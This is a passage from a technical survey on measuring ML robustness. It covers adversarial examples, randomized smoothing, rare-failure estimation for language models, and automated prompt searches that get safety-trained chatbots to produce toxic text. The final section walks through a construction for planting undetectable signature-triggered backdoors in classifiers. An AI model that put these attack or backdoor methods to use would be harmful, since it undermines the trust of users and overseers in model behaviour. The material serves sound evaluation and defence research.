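Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this comparison from linear classifiers to curved boundaries. They proved that a random change must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial one, provided the boundary stays nearly flat over that longer distance. They also studied an attacker who can choose any change within m randomly chosen dimensions. The factor is then about √(d/m), so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the smallest one.

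In tests on four image classifiers, the average change needed was within 10% of this prediction for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. To check for flatness, Fawzi and colleagues inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where three labels met, but they did not measure the curvature in every direction.

### What errors in noise reveal

Sampling with larger changes can show that a failure is probably nearby. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image. If a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

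σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a fraction q of a standard normal distribution lies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 means the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, although the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.5 away from it. A few hundred draws are enough to detect this error rate. With σ = 0.02, the noisy copies would still be about 1.1 away, but only about one in 10^31 would be an error.

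Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to the formula. The largest exceptions were for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest known errors were further away than predicted. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. Gradient search found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.189 and a different wrong label at 0.024. The formula can therefore miss much closer errors of a kind that did not appear in the random samples.

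The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier with an error rate μ below 1/2 on the noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. For most copies at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from any error, the error rate must be below about three in ten million. Confirming that by sampling would take about ten million draws without an error.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes "probabilistic robustness", which lets a classifier fail on a small share of perturbations. This is a reasonable goal if the perturbations occur by chance, but it offers little protection from an attacker. The flat boundary at ε/2 would pass any such test, since its failure rate is below 10^−167.

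### Multilevel splitting

Unlike blind sampling, multilevel splitting takes into account how close each miss comes to failure. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), the method dates from the 1950s, when physicists used it to study how particles pass through matter. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

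The method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to violating the requirement. For a classifier, this can be the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the correct label.

1. Draw N inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the allowed set or takes the score below the level. The copies then spread out over the inputs that reach the level.
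5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level, until the level reaches the point of violation.

Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives an estimate of p. In the two-unit network, the score can be the output, and a violation is an output above 0.9. The exact shares below are for x between 0 and 4, with levels chosen by hand.

| Level | Inputs that reach it | Share of the previous set |
|---|---|---|
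| 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.5 |

The product is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05, which matches the known 5%. Splitting is more useful when the region is tiny. If the limit were 0.999995, p would be 2.5 in a million, and blind sampling would need about 1.2 million draws to find a violation. After the level of 0.5, splitting could use 0.95, 0.995 and so on, each of which keeps a tenth of the previous set. Five such levels give 0.25 × 0.1^5, or 2.5 in a million. A few hundred inputs are enough to estimate each share.

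The number of rounds in splitting grows with the number of zeros in p, while the number of runs in blind sampling grows with 1/p. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per input, or ten million runs of the network per round. For p = 10^−10, splitting takes about 100 million runs, compared with 30 billion for blind sampling to find one failure.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that the network violates 172 of 500 requirements. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Blind sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion draws, which took about three minutes per requirement. On an image classifier with about two million weights, splitting agreed with blind sampling when failures were common enough for blind sampling to measure.

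### When splitting gets stuck

Splitting fails when all the surviving inputs lie on a plateau with the same score. The score then gives no guidance, and the copies move at random until one happens to leave the plateau. Splitting can also fail when the violations are on an isolated peak. Suppose a broad hill rises almost to the point of violation, but the violations are on a narrow peak whose base fills a millionth of the input set. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 starting inputs lands on that base. If none does, the survivors gather on the hill, and small steps cannot take them across the low ground between the hill and the peak.

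Formula networks have many such traps, because a copy near a corner of the box that doesn't satisfy the formula has to pass through regions where the objective is lower or flat to reach a satisfying assignment.

If no violation exists, the levels rise slowly forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the estimate falls below a cutoff. One of their experiments used a cutoff of e^−250, or about 10^−109. Splitting with this cutoff would report zero for the flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, although a single gradient step finds a violation. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable where an attacker chooses the inputs.

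Importance sampling is another way to estimate how often rare failures occur. It draws more often from places where failures seem likely, then gives those draws less weight to correct the estimate. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* warns that importance sampling can do worse than blind sampling when a rare event can happen in several likely ways, because the draws may concentrate on only one of them. Unlike Marzari and colleagues' counting methods, neither importance sampling nor splitting turns an estimate of zero into a guaranteed upper limit on the violations.

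### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can certify a different classifier built from the network. In randomized smoothing, this smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this method. If a label wins a share pA of the votes, with pA above 1/2, then no change to the input with an l2 length below

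R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The network that would lose votes fastest as an attacker moves the input has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. If that network gives the label a share pA of the votes, its boundary is exactly R away, and the share falls to one half only when the input reaches it. No other network with the same share loses its majority at a shorter distance. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how close the original network's errors are, whereas here it gives a guaranteed minimum distance to any change in the smoothed classifier's label.

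The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network still contains the fragile region. Suppose a classifier labels an input "high" if the two-unit network's output exceeds 0.9, and "low" otherwise. At x = 1.8 its label is "low", but the label changes 0.1 away. With σ = 0.5, about 85% of noisy copies of x = 1.8 get the label "low", which certifies a radius of 0.53 for the smoothed classifier. That radius includes x = 2, where the original classifier's label is "high". The smoothed classifier still labels x = 2 "low" because only 16% of its noisy copies land in the fragile region.

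Randomized smoothing doesn't contradict the theorem that certifying a ReLU network is coNP-complete, because it certifies a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself. It also has a small chance of error and can't certify an input when the majority among the sampled predictions is too narrow.

#### How many samples a certificate takes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, that limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. This is the rule of three at a stricter confidence level, with 6.9 in place of 3. Ten million copies, all with the same label, would raise the radius only to about 4.8σ.

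Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 images of the standard test set at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, up to 50 of them could be wrong on average. Predicting a label without certifying it takes far less computation, since 100 copies are usually enough.

Smoothing was the first method to give useful certificates for full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, using a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier that labelled 44% correctly. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so accuracy falls. For scale, a change of l2 length 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 grey levels each.

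#### The barrier for the maximum norm

The certificates are much weaker under the l∞ distance. Changing each of an image's d values by ε gives a change of l2 length ε√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l∞ radius of only R/√d. For an ImageNet image, √d is about 388. The l2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of a third of a grey level, and the radius of 3 covers changes of about two grey levels.

Choosing another kind of noise does not solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give a simple explanation that applies when the noise is independent in each pixel. Suppose a network adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise mostly cancels out, so it changes the total by only about σ√d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε changes it by εd. An ε of a few times σ/√d is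 therefore enough to change the majority label, whatever the distribution of the noise.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They proved that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius and a fixed lead over the second label, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. For changes of 8 grey levels in an ImageNet picture, ignoring constant factors, the noise in each of these pixels would be about 12 times the full range from black to white.

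Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, showed that the barrier also applies when the noise varies from input to input. If a method uses only the probability of each label and can still distinguish clearly different inputs, the l∞ radius it certifies is at most of order 1/√d.

However, larger pictures also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise by a factor of four. So σ can be four times as large, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d. The l∞ radius stays the same if the extra pixels add no detail that the classifier needs.

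For Gaussian noise, a bound in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) limits the l2 radius to about 5σ in any dimension. The bound multiplies a factor of 1/√d by the typical length of the noise, which is σ√d, so the dependence on d cancels.

The barrier does not rule out methods that use more than the label probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention one that is about 100 times slower than the standard calculation. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) mentions double sampling as another possible way around the barrier.

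#### Newer versions

Recent work has mainly reduced the computation that smoothing requires and the accuracy it loses. The best noise level σ differs from picture to picture, but the original proof requires the same σ everywhere. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ has to be constant only within the certified ball. They use one smoothed model to choose σ and a second to choose the label, and certify the smaller of the two radii. This adds about 60% to the computation. At radii from 0.5 to 1 on CIFAR-10, the method certified 15% to 20% more images than earlier methods with variable noise.

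In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, and report using almost ten times less computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions once. This kind of calibration normally guarantees an error rate only on average over inputs like those in the calibration set, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input.

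Small changes to the voting procedure can make the certificates false. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure. In its simplest example, the input is −0.1 and σ is 1. The system labels copies below −1 as A and copies above 1 as B, and discards the rest. A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority switches to B at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

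The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues repair it by counting the discarded copies in the total. The two labels then have 18.4% and 13.6% of all copies, and the version of the formula for two separate shares,

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

gives exactly 0.1. They also found real label changes inside the radii that the uncorrected formula gave for a published confidence filter.

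## Language models: searching text and estimating rare outputs

Most of the search methods in earlier sections make small changes to numbers, such as pixel values. But a language model's input is text, split into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Testing a small model on every one-token prompt takes less than a minute, but with a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token prompts.

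### Searching without small steps

A pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is nothing between the tokens "cat" and "dog". Gradients can still guide the search, because a language model starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Suppose a tester is trying to raise some failure score, and the gradient of the score at one position in the prompt is (3, −2). Swapping a token with the embedding (0.1, 0.4) for one with (0.5, 0.2) changes the two numbers by 0.4 and −0.2, so the predicted rise is

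3 × 0.4 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 1.6

One backward pass gives a predicted score change for every possible token at every position, which is 2 million swaps for a 20-token prompt. These predictions are based on a linear approximation, and embeddings are often too far apart for it to be accurate. The tester therefore runs the model on some of the promising swaps, keeps one that helps, and repeats.

This can miss a failure that requires two particular words together if neither has any effect alone. There are about 2 × 10^12 ways to change two of the 20 tokens, too many to test. Other methods treat points between token embeddings as valid inputs, search among them, and then move to nearby real tokens. The failure can disappear in that last step, much as an input of 1/2 acted as a false trigger in Wurm's one-clause formula.

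Failures are also harder to recognise. A language model usually writes by drawing one token at a time at random, from probabilities it recomputes at each step. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on hundreds of tokens. Random draws aren't differentiable, so testers can't backpropagate a gradient from a verdict on the finished answer to the prompt. They often use a simpler score instead, such as the probability that the model produces one chosen piece of text. A search with that score can miss prompts whose answers show the same failure in different words.

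### Looking for prompts that are known to exist

In 2023, automated searches rarely made safety-trained chatbots produce toxic text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two search methods that could choose up to 30 tokens freely. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, one such chatbot. The low success rates could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak.

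To find out which, they built test cases known to have solutions. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. They tried every possible sequence or, where there were too many, a random million. For example, the token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but a closing bracket is more likely if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". They chose outputs with a probability of about one in a million and ran each search method to find any sequence that produced each chosen output.

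ARCA, the better method, solved 11.1% of the cases, and GBDA solved 3.1%. Allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. By the rule of three, about three million random sequences would have given a 95% chance of finding a solution, so these prompts were not exceptionally hard to find. The failed searches on Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence that it was robust.

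Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept both images and text. Ordinary projected gradient descent on the pixels produced toxic text every time, including on a model that passes its images to Vicuna. The image search could change pixels by any amount, so the comparison with text attacks isn't exact, but it suggests that the discreteness of text had protected the chatbot more than its training had. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text searches would succeed too. The adaptive attacks described earlier, which broke 12 well-known defences, support this.

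More recently, *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 text-search methods using equal amounts of computation and found that some little-used ones beat the usual choices. Such a ranking identifies the best available method, but measuring how much that method misses requires cases with known solutions. The closest recent test of that kind involves searching a model's outputs instead of its prompts, and is described below with the method it was designed to evaluate.

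### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Even when nobody can find a failure, its probability may be worth estimating. This could be the probability that a randomly chosen prompt is one that causes failures, or the probability that a given prompt produces a failure, and confusing the two can be dangerous. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while a second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Both have the same average failure rate, but anyone who discovers a bad prompt can make the first model fail at will. Repeating a single prompt enough times would eventually reveal the second model's problem, but it would reveal the first's only if that prompt happened to be a bad one.

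Both probabilities can be too small for blind sampling. Importance sampling, which the previous section mentioned briefly, can estimate either of them.

### The reweighting formula

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives the answer x to a fixed prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of p(x) · h(x) over all answers. Now let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under another model, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

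Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, in which each harmful answer counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. The formula is exact as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

Suppose a model can give only three answers.

| Answer | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Bad proposal | Weight |
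|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.5 | not needed |
| Harmful A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |
| Harmful B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.49999 | 0.00004 |

The true probability of harm is 0.0001. If we draw 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none is harmful. If we draw 500 from the good proposal, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 4%. We would need five million answers from the original model to match that accuracy.

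The bad proposal also makes half of the answers harmful, but nearly all of the harmful ones are B. With 500 draws, there is a 99.5% chance that A never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If A appears once, it adds 8/500, and the estimate is about 160 times too high. The main danger of importance sampling is that a tester who runs it once will probably get a stable, plausible number that is far too low, even though the formula is correct on average.

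Long answers make it worse, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio for each token. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 tokens, the weight is about 117.

### Rare outputs on one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this formula to harmful answers. They first showed that checking one answer per prompt misses many harmful answers. They gave models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training, and used a judge model to score the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

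Their proposal is a less safe version of the same model, made by shifting its internal signals in a fixed direction. They use two methods to keep the weights under control:

- Mixing the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original model contributes a tenth of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 10.
- Switching back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. All later ratios are then exactly 1, so fewer of them can build up.

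The method uses a small set of requests to choose how strongly to shift the signals, how much to mix and when to switch. It can then estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 answers, and typically needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than blind sampling. This gain is far smaller than the 10,000-fold gain in the three-answer example, where the good proposal made both harmful answers more likely by exactly the same factor.

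The reference values are least reliable for the rarest failures. They come from 10,000 answers per request, so a failure with a probability of 10^−4 would appear about once, and the comparison leaves out requests that produced no failures. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, which is too low for these experiments to confirm.

An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one question about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

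The method would miss harmful answers that the less safe version rarely gives, such as those whose harm is unrelated to the direction of the shift. It also counts a harmful answer as safe if the judge overlooks the harm. Because the method needs the model's weights, outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

### Probabilities as low as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of weak reference values by using events whose probabilities can be calculated accurately. The main event is a particular token appearing somewhere in a continuation of "Once upon a time". At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including those it doesn't draw. If a token has probabilities of 2, 1 and 3 in a billion at three successive steps, that continuation contributes 6 in a billion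 to the average across continuations, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, this gives reference values with a standard error of about 1%. Counting appearances directly would take about 10^11 continuations to get within 10% for an event with a probability of 10^−9.

The proposal distribution is a copy of the model with retrained weights. Because the event almost never happens at first, training rewards a stand-in score, here the average log-probability of the wanted token. It also penalises the copy for moving away from the original model, and the penalty grows when the importance weights of the sampled continuations become too uneven. After training, the method draws new continuations and applies the exact importance-sampling formula, so a poor stand-in score makes the estimate less reliable but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

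The tests required 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For GPT-2, with 50-token continuations and probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the method needed about 1,100 continuations after training, while blind sampling needed 92 million. With training included, the method used about 950 times less computation than blind sampling.

The gains were smaller for combinations of words. One event required three given words to appear in any order and had a probability of about 4 in a million. For this event, the method used 11 times less computation than blind sampling. For a similar event with a probability of 5 in 10,000, it used 11 times more, because training took more computation than it saved.

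These events are known to be possible, so the experiments also test whether a search can find them, as do the GPT-2 cases that Carlini and colleagues built. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a rival that changes a continuation in small steps and tends to keep changes that raise a score. They gave the rival 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. It worked for moderately rare events but never produced one with a probability below about 10^−5. Small changes to a text may not lead from one way of reaching an event to another, much as multilevel splitting can get stuck at the wrong local maximum.

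The retrained copy can also miss some of the ways an event happens. If training makes one route to the event very common, another may never appear in any batch. The weights will then look even, because the missing route would have had the largest ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no check on the observed weights can rule this out. Their stand-in score was also unusually informative. For an event such as an AI agent deleting important data, someone would have to devise a score that covers all the likely routes. The definition of the event would also leave out any failure that nobody anticipated.

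### Rare inputs to small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare inputs by estimating how often a random prompt leads a model to a chosen next token. The models always output their most likely next token, so only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton draw each prompt token independently from a fixed distribution, such as one over English words or pieces of computer code.

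They used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are small enough to run 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) times on each of eight kinds of prompt to get reference probabilities. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimation method about 2^16 (65,536) runs, so few that blind sampling would usually never produce the target token. The lowest reference probabilities are themselves uncertain, because an event with probability 10^−9 happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

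Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first, ITGIS, still draws each token independently but favours tokens that, based on the gradient, should raise the target's score. The second, MHIS, takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time guided by the gradient, so it can find pairs of tokens that raise the score together.

The other two use activation extrapolation, which measures the model's internal signals on ordinary prompts and calculates how often they would combine to produce the target. None of those prompts has to produce the target itself. Suppose an output requires two signals to be high at once, and each is high on one prompt in 1,000. In 10,000 random prompts, each signal is high about ten times, and they are probably never high together. If the signals are independent, we can pair every value of the first with every value of the second. Both are high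 in about 100 of the 100 million pairs, which gives an estimate of one in a million.

The better of these methods, QLD, splits the model's final internal signals from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. The simpler one, GLD, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the error measure is

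p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The averages over the eight kinds of prompt were as follows.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
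| GLD (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The last row represents blind sampling. Importance sampling did best at every size, and its random-walk version did better than the other in the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because tokens interact more in larger models, so adding up their separate effects works less well. None of the methods was very accurate. An estimate 11 times too high or 4 times too low would have an error of about 1.48. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a curve fitted to other tokens whose probabilities were known. In practice, a tester would rarely have those known probabilities.

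Importance sampling misses any failure whose inputs its search can't find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the bits as random. Activation extrapolation could succeed in such a case.

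However, activation extrapolation produces no witness, and its estimate is wrong when its assumption of independence is false. If the two signals in the example were never high together, the estimate would still be one in a million. If an unusual prompt activated a mechanism that was inactive in all the samples, as a planted trigger might, the ordinary signals might contain no trace of it. More runs improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than the importance sampling methods, so the assumption of independence was already causing errors in these small models.

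### Rare inputs without access to the weights

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures using only a model's answers. Because there are no small steps between tokens, their method, RareTrap, builds each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points among the embeddings of a separate, smaller model, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. The numbers can change gradually, although the prompt changes only when a different token becomes the nearest to one of the points.

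RareTrap then applies multilevel splitting. One of its scores is the length of the answer, and an answer of at least 20,000 tokens counts as a failure because it wastes so much computation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Each was reached by a tenth of the previous set of prompts, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

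0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. Blind sampling would need about 9,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. Estimates for ten open models given the same distribution of prompts ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

Eshra and colleagues note that none of these figures is a failure rate in ordinary use, because the prompts aren't built to resemble what people write. When they built the prompts from a different small model, some estimates changed by a factor of more than 50. The method is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

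RareTrap would miss failures that depend on meaningful requests if its prompts almost never contain such requests. It also needs a score that rises before the failure happens. Length works well, but whether a model reveals a password is a yes-or-no outcome that wouldn't show whether a prompt was getting closer to failure. The open models always chose the most likely next token, so RareTrap can't detect their rare outputs on a prompt that usually works. The two commercial models sampled their answers randomly, so the estimates for them mix rare inputs with rare outputs. RareTrap's estimates agreed with those from blind sampling in the four cases where both were tried, but its estimates for much rarer events haven't been checked.

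### Forecasting from a small test

A company may test a model on 1,000 requests before releasing it to users who will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how likely the riskiest of those later requests is to produce a harmful output. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test request, even if none has appeared, and study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

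Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. In other words, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose this factor is one half, and that one request in 100 has a probability of harm of at least 10^−8.

| Requests | Highest probability expected | Source |
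|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1 | Forecast |

All 1,000 test requests would probably get harmless answers, but the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in ten. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues find its constants by taking logarithms twice and then fitting a straight line to the ten highest test results.

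They tested this on four models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test results.

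Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model to compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. The estimates by Angell and colleagues can replace this shortcut. If 1% of test requests have a probability of harm above some limit, the chance that at least one of 500 new requests exceeds that limit is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Angell and colleagues found that such forecasts matched the results on held-out requests. The test was fairly easy because they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both sets.

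Forecasting assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so it doesn't cover users who change their approach after each refusal, or uses of the model that were absent from the test. Even when the distributions match, it can miss a failure that has a different cause from the ones behind the ten highest results. If one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, there is a 98% chance that a test of 1,000 requests will not include it. The ten highest results would then contain no information about that phrase, but 100,000 later requests would include it about twice.

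## Backdoors and weak inputs protected by cryptography

The phrase in the last example was rare by accident. But whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor with a trigger so unusual that no practical number of tests would include it.

An earlier section showed that detecting triggers is hard in the worst case. Worst-case hardness is of limited use to attackers, because they need the particular model they deliver to be hard to analyse. Cryptography supplies problems that are hard on randomly generated instances, and whoever generates an instance can know its solution. For example, it is easy to multiply two large secret primes, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. Assuming that such problems are hard is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but nobody has proved the converse.

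A defender may want to do three different things:

- Detection: tell whether someone tampered with the model.
- Triggering: find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour.
- Removal: make the model safe to use, whether or not anyone has found a trigger.

One of these can be easy while another is infeasible. Suppose a login program accepts a second, secret password and stores only a scrambled version of it that nobody can unscramble. A programmer who reads the code can see the extra check and delete it, but can't work out the password.

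### A trigger that only one person can produce

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications. But the company could secretly sell customers a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

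Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many others. The backdoor works as follows:

1. Treat most of each input as a message and the rest, such as the least important digits, as a possible signature.
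2. Add a component to the classifier that uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for the message.
3. If it is valid, give the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, give the original classifier's output.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. It would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing each of those values by at most one level.

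The search methods from earlier sections have little chance of finding a backdoor triggered by a valid signature. If a random string of bits is a valid signature with probability 2^−128, blind sampling needs about 10^38 draws. Multilevel splitting has nothing to guide it, because a signature with one wrong bit produces the same output as one that is completely wrong. A complete verifier would eventually find a trigger, but if it always did so quickly, it could also be used to forge signatures quickly.

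Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography relies on them. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help a tester create new ones.

This remains true if the tester can read the weights, but detecting the backdoor may then be easy. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the component that checks signatures. For some signature schemes it fits into a network with four layers, so adding it to a deeper network doesn't increase the depth. An engineer who recognised the component would know that the classifier has a backdoor and could remove it, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

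Goldwasser and colleagues say that Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already used signatures to build "computationally robust" classifiers, meaning that adversarial examples may exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose units compute

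cos(2π(g · x + b))

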